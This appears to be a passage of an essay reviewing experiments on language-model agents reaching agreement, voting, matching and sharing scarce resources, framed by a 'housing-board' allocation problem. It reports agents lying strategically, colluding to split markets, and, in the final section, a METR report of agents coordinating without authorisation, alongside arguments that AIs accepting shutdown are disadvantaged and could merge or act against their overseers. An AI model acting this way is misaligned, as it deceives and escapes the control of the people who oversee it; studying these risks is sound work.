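Language-model agents are less predictable than conventional programs, which run a lottery or a consensus protocol exactly as written. This is because each agent works out from a text prompt what to propose, report or take. Researchers have separately tested such agents on parts of the housing-board problem: settling on one option, voting, reporting rankings and sharing a scarce resource. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025 and are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

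### Settling on a number when nobody cares which

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested agents with no conflict of interest. They gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a random number from 0 to 50 and told the group to agree on one of these starting numbers. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a reason, saw the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

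The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small open models from 2025 that are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

| Runs in which every agent was honest | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All 600 runs | 41.6% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned of possible saboteurs | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |

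Most failures were stalls, in which the group ran out of rounds. Berdoz and colleagues give no exact share, but they report that groups seldom stopped on an invalid result. The warning did harm even though these runs had no saboteurs, and groups that weren't warned finished in about half the time.

The task has an easy solution. If every agent adopts the lowest number proposed in the first round, the group agrees after one exchange, whatever its size. Any similar rule would work, but the agents have to choose the same one. Two agents that are both willing to compromise can still fail to agree, because if each switches to the other's number in the same round, they have only swapped numbers.

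Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. A single saboteur made the success rate collapse, although one saboteur among nine agents is well within the classical fault-tolerance bounds. The saboteurs couldn't even tell different agents different things. They mostly prevented agreement and rarely steered the group to a bad number.

Anand and Pappas tested a remedy on an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Their groups had 15 honest agents and a varying number of saboteurs instructed to push the numbers up or down. Before each honest agent made its next proposal, a simple program deleted the highest and lowest numbers that agent had received. The table shows the success rates over ten runs when the program deleted six numbers from each end.

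| Saboteurs | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Extra rounds did not make up for the lack of a filter. Unfiltered groups with six or nine saboteurs succeeded in at most one run in ten, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The filter helped even without saboteurs, probably because it left each agent with only two or three numbers from the middle of the range, so all of them saw nearly the same thing. The saboteurs were easy to filter out because they proposed extreme numbers, which the filter deletes. Anand and Pappas warn that a saboteur proposing moderate numbers could evade it. In a network where each agent heard from only some of the others, the agents did well without the filter, and adding it helped little.

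Residents couldn't use this filter on assignments of flats, because it only works on proposals that lie on a single scale, and there is no highest or lowest assignment.

### Voting and discussion

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compares three ways for a group of agents to settle on an answer. In a consensus protocol, the agents discuss until they agree. In a voting protocol, they vote on the proposed answers, and in a judge protocol, one agent picks the winner. All the agents ran on Llama 3, a 2024 model family that is now several generations old.

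| Type of task | Tests used | Better protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA | Consensus |
| Logic | StrategyQA, MuSR, hard mathematics problems, SQuAD 2.0 | Voting or a judge |

Adding agents could improve the answers, but longer discussions made them worse. Groups also did better when each agent first worked out its own solution instead of starting from a shared draft. Kaesberg cites earlier work by Yang and colleagues in which the order of the options influenced the models' votes. In a vote over assignments, whoever ordered the list could use this to influence the result.

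*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. The debaters were open models ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B, none of them close to the current frontier. Premature consensus occurred in 71% of failed debates but in only 20% of successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%, so the successful groups differed mainly in recovering from their mistakes. Many failures began in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers.

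Pitre and colleagues found no significant drop in failures when a group grew from three agents to seven. Independent voters would have benefited much more from the increase. If each voter has a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, a majority of three is wrong 22% of the time and a majority of seven 13%. In the debates, the larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a minority that had the correct answer. Access to a search tool helped far more than adding agents, cutting the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

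All these questions have a correct answer, so the experiments test how well a group pools its judgement. The whole group gains when an agent drops a wrong answer for a right one, and the agent loses nothing. But a resident who gives up their claim to flat a loses the flat, however good the other side's argument is. A protocol that is good at finding the right answer may therefore be useless for settling a conflict of interest.

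Kaesberg recounts a human case that did involve such a conflict, from a 1994 study by Jones. A citizens' task force was considering a controversial public housing proposal. In the first year it worked by consensus, which was slow and left some members unhappy with the result. In the second year it required a two-thirds vote. Members felt they had more influence, but the process failed when some stayed away for strategic reasons. Agents whose only goal is the right answer have no reason to stay away like this.

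### Free negotiation or a fixed procedure?

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, gave agents conflicting interests. Five applicants had to match with five places, described as jobs, high schools or nurseries. Unlike the flats in the housing-board problem, the places also had agents and rankings. Every agent knew all the rankings, and the researchers ran each combination of setting, rankings and model 100 times.

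In the negotiated versions, applicants and places exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds, and an applicant could make a formal application at any time. A program either paired them at random in each round or let the applicants choose whom to approach. In the other versions, each applicant submitted one ranking and a program computed the result. The programs used five procedures:

- **Random serial dictatorship**, top trading cycles and the Boston procedure, all described in earlier sections. The last two used the places' rankings as priorities.
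- **Deferred acceptance**, in which applicants apply in order of preference. Each place provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the others, who then apply elsewhere.
- **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance**, which sets aside some of the places' priorities when they hurt other applicants without helping the applicant who holds them.

A result is stable if no applicant and place would both prefer each other to what they got. Hoshino and colleagues called a result efficient if it was Pareto-optimal for the applicants.

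| | Stable results | Efficient results |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, random partners | At most 60% | At most 46% |
| Negotiation, chosen partners | Mostly below 70% | Mostly below 70% |
| Deferred acceptance | At least 86% | Depends on the rankings |
| Random serial dictatorship | Depends on the rankings | At least 99% |

Negotiation sometimes succeeded. When applicants chose whom to approach, 99% or 100% of the results were stable in three of the settings. With one set of rankings, GPT-5.2 agents reached an efficient result in 84% to 93% of runs. But these successes depended heavily on the rankings, which residents can't choose.

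The applicants were also more honest than people usually are.

| Procedure | Strategy-proof for applicants? | Honest AI agents | Honest people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | About 70% |

The comparison with people is loose for random serial dictatorship, because the instructions differed. For the other two procedures, Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and rankings from a human experiment.

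Honesty fell sharply under the Boston procedure, where lying can help an agent, and those who lied often got a better place. Under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, many lies backfired. Top trading cycles was an exception. It is strategy-proof, but Gemini agents typically reported honestly only 70% to 90% of the time, perhaps because they didn't fully understand the procedure, which is much harder to follow than picking in turn.

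Some agents named the procedure and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither. They may have been recalling textbook advice, in which case they might not be honest under an unfamiliar procedure. Results also varied with the prompt's wording, even though the formal problem was the same. About 60% were efficient when the prompt described a job market, compared with 67% for schools and nurseries.

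The program acted as the housing board by collecting the rankings, drawing the order and imposing the result, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can manage without a board. Random serial dictatorship always produces an efficient assignment when applicants report honestly, so the 99% figure mainly reflects their honesty.

The models were the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 and a September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.2 was a leading model at the time, but newer models had overtaken it by late 2026. Hoshino and colleagues also ran it with reasoning switched off.

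### Competing for limited capacity

Agents that share a power supply or a network connection may face the same conflict many times a day. In Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. They couldn't communicate, but they knew the capacity and saw how many agents had made requests in recent rounds. The system overloaded if requests exceeded capacity. Agents earned a point if they requested when there was no overload or held back when there was one, and lost a point otherwise.

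When four agents shared a system with a capacity of two, groups of larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Mori and Johnson compare these rates with the 31.25% expected if each agent tossed a coin. The larger models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of which dates from 2025.

The coin is a fair baseline for judging safety but not self-interest, because the scoring gives agents little reason to hold back. If two agents are already making requests, a third loses a point by staying out, because there is no overload, and also loses a point by joining in and causing one.

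We can calculate what self-interested agents would do if they chose at random. Let p be the chance that each of the other three makes a request. Requesting pays if at most one of them does so, and holding back pays only if all three do. The two choices are equally good when

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

which gives p ≈ 0.65. If all four agents request with this probability, the system overloads in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as self-interested agents choosing at random, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

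Mori and Johnson caution that their runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities the prompts assigned, so model size may not explain the whole gap. Personality had a very large effect. The table shows results for the larger models when three agents with the same personality competed for one unit.

| Personality in the prompt | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
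| Trend-following | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

For comparison, independent agents that each made a request with probability 1/3 would cause an overload in 26% of rounds.

The agents also shared the resource very unequally. Across all the runs, nearly half of the 154 agents made requests in about 85% of rounds but rarely succeeded, because they kept causing overloads. Another quarter made requests in only 20% of rounds, and their longest stretch without the resource averaged more than 73 rounds. These types come from a statistical method that sorted the agents by their behaviour after the runs. Mori and Johnson call them "tribes", but the members of a tribe came from separate runs and never formed a group.

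In Johnson's related experiment with seven very small models, independent coin flips caused the fewest overloads unless the resource was plentiful. When it could serve more than about half of the agents, diverse agents that learned from experience almost never overloaded it and did better than the coin flips. These agents formed factions during a run, but the experiment's program contained rules for joining and leaving factions.

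A shared resource can also shrink through overuse. In Chopra (2026), *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, six identical agents ran fishing companies for 35 rounds, each trying to maximise its own catch from one slowly regenerating stock. In one version, they told their neighbours what they had decided and why. In the other, they also signalled how they would change their fishing if circumstances changed. A program running beside each agent combined its neighbours' signals and used them to guide the agent's next decision.

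| | Decisions and reasons only | With conditional signals |
|---|---|---|
| Fish stock after the crash | 29 | 701 |
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

In both versions, the agents quickly drove the stock from about 2,500 to under 200. Without the signals, they cut back at different times, and one agent's surge could undo the others' restraint. With the signals, they slowed down together and the stock partly recovered, though only to 28% of its original size.

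Chopra describes his own group's system and doesn't name the model, so readers can't tell how far the model is behind the current best. He also gives only one set of figures for each version. The result is still plausible, because everybody benefits from a larger stock. Conditional signals would be less useful to residents who all want flat a, since a second flat doesn't appear when one of them holds back.

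### Markets among agents

In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents that consider themselves suited to the next step of a task bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward from the task. An agent can therefore earn money by leaving the work in a state that others will pay to continue. Agents that run out of money disappear, and variants of successful and failed agents replace them. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) gives the group size as 10 to 17 agents.

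| Task | Market of limited agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 60% | 50% for a debate between agents |
| Cost of a data-transfer plan | 657 | 930 for a program-evolving agent |

The 57.0% for mathematics comes from the best run. The average was 43.9%, below the single agent's score but far above the group's starting score of 15.9%. John reports that performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auction. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. Other tasks used newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, but these were also smaller than the leading models.

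The agents had little scope for conflict, although an auction for the right to act resembles a procedure for dividing a scarce item. They all worked on the same task, and they didn't choose their bids. The system set each newcomer's bid slightly above those of its rivals, to make sure that it got a trial, and then never changed the bid. The experiment shows that prices can organise a division of labour, but it doesn't show that they can reconcile agents with different goals.

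*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) comes closer to a real market because its participants learn what to bid. In a simulated market for news, small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents closed 82% of the accuracy gap between one small agent working alone and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about a tenth of the larger model's cost.

The results are less encouraging when language models have to trade for themselves. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated classic economic experiments with AI agents in place of people. They used a double auction, in which buyers announce what they will pay, sellers announce what they will accept, and a trade happens when two offers meet. Prices took longer than in human markets to approach the level that balances supply and demand, or never reached it, so the goods went less reliably to the buyers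 who valued them most. Behaviour varied widely between model families, and between buyers and sellers.

### Conformity and factions

Groups of agents can also agree too easily. ScienceAlert reports that Giordano De Marzo and colleagues had up to 1,000 agents choose between two meaningless options. One agent at a time saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority, but most of the ten models tested still tended to follow it. A small lead could grow until the whole group had made the same choice.

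De Marzo and colleagues found that the models obey the same law as a magnet, in which many atoms align in one direction. They differ only in what the researchers call the "majority force". The simplest textbook model of a magnet shows how this works. Let m be the lead of the first option, from −1 if nobody has chosen it to 1 if everybody has. An agent then chooses that option with probability

½(1 + tanh(βm))

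where β is the strength of the pull. If 60% of the group favours an option, m is 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent chooses it with probability 69%, so the lead tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the probability is only 55%, and the lead tends to shrink. The dividing line is β = 1.

The largest group that could reach a consensus was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. All four models date from 2024.

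Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Berdoz and colleagues, whose groups of 16 mostly failed. De Marzo's agents had two options instead of up to 16 different starting numbers, and they moved one at a time, so they couldn't keep swapping positions. They also didn't have to recognise that they had agreed and vote to stop.

Conformity would help agents choose one building but hinder them if they needed separate flats. It can also spread bad choices. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that, in later work, groups of individually well-behaved agents settled into harmful collective behaviour through conformity alone. Removing the conditions that had caused the shift didn't simply reverse it.

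In other conditions, large groups split. *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (Engelland, 2026) describes an experiment by Liza Pavlova and Hidenori Tanaka of NTT Research. Each agent saw a small piece of a country's flag, and the group had to identify the flag by talking. Accuracy rose as the group grew from four agents to about 16, because together they saw more of the flag. It then fell as the group grew further, to 128.

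When 64 agents tried to identify the French flag, one camp insisted on France and another on Peru. Peru's flag has red and white vertical stripes, so an agent that sees only red and white has no evidence against it. An agent that sees blue can rule Peru out, but each agent heard from only a few others. Pavlova attributes the camps to this limited communication rather than to habits the models learned from people. De Marzo's agents, by contrast, saw everyone's choice.

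Teams that mixed models did better than teams made up only of the newest one. The model that was worst at reading the flag was the best at combining the others' reports. Engelland doesn't name the models, so it's unclear how close they are to the frontier.

The camps formed even though every agent wanted the right answer. Residents who all want flat a already disagree about who should get it, and they could also split into camps over who promised what.

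### Would stronger models do better?

More capable models would probably be better at agreeing on a single option. Qwen3-14B succeeded four times as often as Qwen3-8B at settling on a number, and the more capable models De Marzo tested could generally reach agreement in larger groups. Today's strongest models may well find the number game easy, so it would be a mistake to quote the 41.6% success rate as a fact about AI agents in general.

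We have much less reason to expect the same improvement in sharing. Agents that share a resource have to make different choices, and a stronger tendency to follow the majority makes this harder. Mori and Johnson's larger models did worse than the smaller ones, though their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The models in the naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues also found it harder to differ than to match, though reasoning before choosing helped. More capable models may also be better at finding lies that benefit them, like those Hoshino's agents found under the Boston procedure.

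However, a stronger model could suggest a lottery or a rota. In Mori and Johnson's game, four agents taking turns in pairs would never have overloaded the system, but they had no way to propose this to each other.

### What remains untested

None of the experiments described here had agents vote on complete assignments, either by each naming one or by comparing two at a time. Hoshino's negotiations come closest to the housing-board problem, but the places had preferences and the applicants never voted. Such votes could be tested in large groups, since De Marzo tested 1,000 agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies hundreds of agents in social dilemmas, where choices that are rational for each agent can leave the group worse off.

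The agents also never had to choose a procedure for dividing items, run its lottery or hand over an item after losing. The researchers or their software did all of this. We therefore don't know whether agents that report honestly to a program would also reveal an unfavourable number in a draw, or accept flat c if nobody could force them to.

A direct test would have ten agents negotiate over ten flats, once when each agent prefers a different flat and once when all rank the flats identically. When their first choices differ, the agents only need to share them to find an assignment that suits everyone, so failure would point to the kind of stalling that Berdoz and colleagues observed. If they succeeded there but failed with identical rankings, the conflict of interest would be the likely cause.

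The same ten agents could then vote on the earlier cycle, in which every change wins 9 to 1. If each agent considers only which flat it would get next, the group will vote its way back to the starting allocation, but an agent that looked further ahead might propose a lottery instead.

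## How good a model of many AI agents is the housing-board problem?

The housing-board problem assumes that the agents divide fixed, indivisible items, have separate interests, can't pay one another, can't make binding promises, and have equal standing. Whether AI agents meet three of these five assumptions depends largely on what they share.

| Assumption | Computing power | Tasks | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
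| Items are fixed and indivisible | Partly true: agents can take turns on a machine | Mostly true: one agent usually does each task | False: agents can split money |
| Agents can't pay one another | False: they can trade machine time | False: one can pay another to take over | True in effect: the money is what they are dividing |
| Promises aren't binding | Often false: a program can control access | Often true: careless work is hard to detect | Often false: a program can cap spending |

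### Items that agents can split

Suppose three agents all value an hour on machines a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0. If they rotate every hour, each gets 6.33 an hour on average. A lottery has the same expected value, but one agent ends up with only c. Taking turns therefore makes agreement much easier, even when the rankings are identical.

However, splitting can be wasteful. Suppose two agents each have a job that needs ten hours on the same machine. If they alternate every few minutes, both jobs finish after about 20 hours. If one job runs first, it finishes after 10 hours and the other still finishes after 20. Alternating therefore isn't Pareto-optimal, but to do better, the agents again have to agree on who goes first.

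Majority voting doesn't work any better with divisible items. If three agents divide 90 credits, an equal split of (30, 30, 30) loses to (45, 45, 0), which loses to (60, 10, 20), which loses to (30, 30, 30), each time by 2 votes to 1. Every split loses to another that divides all of one agent's credits between the other two.

The total may not be fixed either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team of agents with a daily pool of credits for an online service. Any agent that limits its use loses out to those that don't, so the pool may run out early. In simulations of this kind of problem, the best of 15 language models from 2024 or earlier avoided a collapse only 54% of the time (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). Monitoring, enforceable quotas and gradually increasing penalties can protect a shared pool, but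 someone still has to set each agent's quota.

### Do the agents have separate interests?

The housing-board problem is a better model when agents work for different owners and nobody runs the system they share. A company that deploys several agents on one project can give them all the same goal. If a fast processor would save ten hours on one job and two on another, agents that care only about the total time saved will all want the first job to get it. The company can also make the decision itself, using its scheduling software as the housing board.

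Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of agents can fail:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals reach an outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where others want them to compete.

To study miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues tested driving agents based on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. They trained one agent to move right for emergency vehicles and another to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for agents without this training. The researchers expect such failures to become rarer as AI improves, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse.

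They also point out that two agents who want the same prize don't share a goal if only one can win it. Copies of one model, each told to finish its own task first, are therefore rivals, like residents who all want flat a.

If three residents rank three flats identically, all six possible assignments are Pareto-optimal, so any of them would count as a success under this definition of conflict. There would be conflict only if the residents failed to agree and left flats empty. The definition accounts for the loss from deadlock, but not for the dispute over who gets which flat.

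Collusion can look like a solution to the housing-board problem. If three agents agree in advance which of them will bid for which machine, they avoid a dispute but deprive the seller of competition. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents divided up markets this way without being told to. So agents can sometimes agree on how to share things out when they benefit from doing so.

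Interests can also be partly shared. Suppose agent 1 values flats a and b at 10 and 9, agent 2 values them at 10 and 0, and agent 1 counts each point of agent 2's value as w points of its own. Keeping flat a is worth 10 to agent 1 and giving it up is worth 9 + 10w, so agent 1 gives up the flat if w is above 0.1. If both agents value the flats at 10 and 9, agent 1 gives it up only if w is above 1, which means caring more about agent 2 than about itself. A little concern for others can therefore settle a dispute when one agent needs the item much more, but not when both need it equally.

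### Payments and promises

Payments make agreement easier for agents that have money. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way and is paid in a currency for AI agents, which it can spend on a request that matters more to its user.

But payments can't guarantee every worthwhile deal. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) cites a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite. If a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item, no procedure can ensure that they make every worthwhile trade, need no outside money and never expect to lose by taking part.

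The loss may be modest. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, so a trade is worthwhile half the time. The best procedure that meets the other two conditions allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 2.5, which happens 28% of the time. It still achieves 84% of the possible gains, because the worthwhile trades it misses are the least valuable.

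Software can enforce simple promises, but a contract that covers every possible event is harder to write. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a proof by Huang and colleagues that no mechanism can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents do and what would be best for the group when contracts are incomplete. Agents that also care about the group's welfare can close it. Huang and colleagues created such agents by adding an instruction to the agents' prompts. A company that runs all the agents can easily do this, but if the agents have different owners, each owner has a reason to leave the instruction out.

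### Unequal agents

AI agents often differ in their abilities, budgets and alternatives. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide 100 hours of computing time, and neither gets any if they fail. They might well settle on 50 hours each. But if agent 1 could get 40 hours elsewhere without a deal, agreeing gives the two agents only 60 more hours in total than not agreeing. Splitting that gain equally gives agent 1 a total of 70 hours and agent 2 only 30.

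Unequal standing can therefore suggest a settlement where equal agents would have no reason to favour one settlement over another, but the result may be very unfair. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A powerful enough agent could impose an assignment on the others, which would end the dispute without making the result any fairer.

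### Could AI systems merge their goals?

Advanced AI systems might avoid the dispute by giving up their separate goals. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs with cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when they don't know enough about each other. A merger avoids some of these problems, but makes it harder to ensure that managers act in the owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging could be much more attractive for AIs, because they could create a third AI to pursue a compromise goal.

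The economist Robin Hanson argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots used the same laws with each other as with people. Wei Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so preserving today's laws would probably not protect people. He also argued that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't. Such safety measures could then put an AI at a competitive disadvantage.

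The simplest merged goal is a weighted sum. If each agent assigns a number to every outcome, the merged AI maximises

w × (agent 1's value) + (1 − w) × (agent 2's value)

The agents then have to choose the weight w. If both value flat a at 10 and flat b at 9, the merged AI gives flat a to agent 1 when w is above 1/2 and to agent 2 when it is below, so the agents' disagreement over w is about who gets flat a.

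The weights also depend on the scale each agent uses. Suppose agent 1 values flat a at 10 and the other flat at 9, while agent 2 values them at 10 and 0. Agent 1 gets flat a only if its weight w is above 10/11. If agent 1 multiplies its numbers by ten, its preferences stay the same, but it gets flat a whenever w is above 1/2. John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values. But as Treutlein notes in an online discussion, the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

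Even so, bargaining over a few weights should be easier than bargaining over every outcome. Ten agents need to settle only nine weights, since the tenth follows from the others, and can then use them for every later decision. Ten flats can be assigned to ten agents in 3,628,800 ways, and the agents might have to bargain again each time they share something.

This example shows how much two agents could gain and what they would still dispute. Every day they divide two items, a and b. Each agent always values a at 10, but its value for b is equally likely to be 9 or 0 each day, independently of the other agent's. The table shows the average value each agent gets per day, assuming that the merged AI knows their true values and breaks ties by tossing a coin.

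| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss every day | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| A merged goal with equal weights | 8.38 | 8.38 |
| A merged goal with 51% of the weight on agent 1 | 9.75 | 7.00 |

With equal weights, both agents gain because item a goes to whichever of them needs it more that day. But if agent 1's weight is raised to 51%, it wins every tie, and agent 2 would do better with the daily coin toss. Because both can gain, the agents have good reason to agree on weights, and equal weights are an obvious choice if they have equal standing. If they don't, agreeing on weights could be as hard as agreeing on the original division.

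The stakes are lower if small changes in the weights have small effects. Suppose two agents share 100 machine hours. If every hour is equally valuable to them, a 51% weight on agent 1 gives it all 100 hours. If the value to each agent grows only with the square root of its hours, the same weight gives agent 1 about 52.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) raises the further practical objection that AIs may not have explicit goals to combine, and compares reading another AI's code to understanding a person from an MRI scan. AIs might still be able to identify the parts of their neural networks that encode their goals and combine those. Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that larger language models have more coherent preferences, which makes this somewhat more plausible. But coherent answers to questions about preferences don't show that an AI could extract another's goals,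 check that they are genuine and build a successor that pursues both AIs' goals.

### Gradual coordination through law and trade

Matthew Barnett, a writer and researcher on AI, expects AI coordination to improve gradually. He thinks greater intelligence won't automatically bring near-perfect coordination, and some AIs will be better at it than others. He also thinks people will probably hand over control of the world to AIs when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do. If so, people won't face a perfectly united group of AIs while humans are still in charge.

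Barnett expects much of this coordination to happen through law, trade and compromise. Agents with different values and different amounts of power need ways to settle their disputes, and even the powerful usually lose less by working within a legal system than by fighting. Some AIs may coordinate better with each other than with everyone else, but he doesn't think this would necessarily make the legal system collapse.

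He also argues that gradual change would give people time to notice AIs acting more like a single agent and to pull back if the downsides became too great. This argument is reasonable if the change is slow and visible, but people may notice a danger and still fail to agree on what to do about it. Gradual improvement could also end in the kind of merger Dai describes.

In Barnett's picture, courts and property rights do much of what the missing housing board would do, by establishing who owns what so that agents can trade from known starting points. In Dai's picture, the merged AI decides the allocation itself. Both expect advanced AIs to overcome many of the difficulties that the residents face, but they disagree about whether the solution would keep the laws that protect people.

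### Designing institutions for agents

Several works from 2026 argue that people should design the institutions under which AI agents interact. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues) argues that agents that each behave well alone can still produce unsafe results when they share computing power, databases or code. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* draws on Elinor Ostrom's work to argue that large-scale cooperation lasts when institutions make it worthwhile for each participant.

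Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph", which specifies who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how to record and review evidence. They aim to make following the rules each agent's best option, whatever its private goals.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, sets out seven principles and applies them to scientific research by AI agents. One is that those who benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it. For example, an operator whose agents submit papers to a journal would have to earn credits by having those agents review other papers. Törnberg recognises that this could encourage superficial reviews, so the reviews would need checking too.

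These institutions can't simply copy human ones. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* reports that cooperation in one experiment rose from 19% to 85% when agents could cut ties with those that cheated. But an agent that cheats can return as a new copy, so Törnberg wants to hold identifiable people or organisations accountable for what their agents do.

These proposals restore much of what the residents lack. They address how to design a good housing board for AI agents, but they offer less help to agents that must choose their own rules. Each agent may favour rules that benefit it, just as a long-standing tenant favours picking by length of tenancy. Törnberg's answer is to have legitimate human authorities set the agents' purposes and decide which risks are acceptable. Most of the principles remain untested on AI agents, and Törnberg proposes running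 matched groups of agents under different rules to see which work.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Agents may also need a lot of communication before they agree about the facts. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies N agents, which may include people, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents have different information and beliefs about which state they are in, so they expect different scores. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores on each objective differ by no more than a small ε.

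Nayebi proves that, in the worst cases, any method requires a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M N² log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and going from three agents to ten multiplies it by about 11. The formula describes how the amount of communication grows in hard cases, so it doesn't give the number of messages a particular group would need. Nayebi also gives a method that always lets agents with unlimited computing power reach agreement, but agents with limited computing power may need exponentially more time. He concludes that people should focus on a small set of objectives instead of trying to encode all human values.

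Nayebi's agents have more in common than the residents do. They all use the same scoring function for each objective, and they know what kinds of information the others have, but not what the others have observed. They can start with different beliefs, but they report honestly. Nayebi notes that strategic misreporting could only make agreement harder.

The residents could reach this kind of agreement and still have a dispute. Suppose the three objectives are how good an assignment is for resident 1, for resident 2 and for resident 3. If all three residents already know that the assignment (a, b, c) is worth 10, 9 and 0 to them respectively, they agree on every score without exchanging any messages, but they still haven't agreed on who gets flat a.

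Nayebi's result is therefore about a different difficulty, which agents may face before they start dividing things. Shortening the list of objectives, as he advises, would reduce this difficulty, but agents with different interests may disagree about which objectives to drop.

### Disagreement over shares is not a safety guarantee

AI agents can struggle to divide things and still act together. Agents with a shared aim may have nothing to divide, since a discovery that helps one of them can help them all. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the research organisation METR, reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents with a common objective worked together without authorisation, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

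Agents may also cooperate first and argue about the shares later. Suppose ten agents can obtain 100 hours of computing time only by acting together, and they expect to waste half of it in a dispute over who gets what. Each would still get five hours on average, compared with none if they didn't act together.

Rivals can even agree to divide something among themselves at the expense of outsiders. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, competing European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without the consent of the people who lived there. Giving AI agents competing goals is therefore weak protection if the agents can all gain by working together against the people who set those goals.
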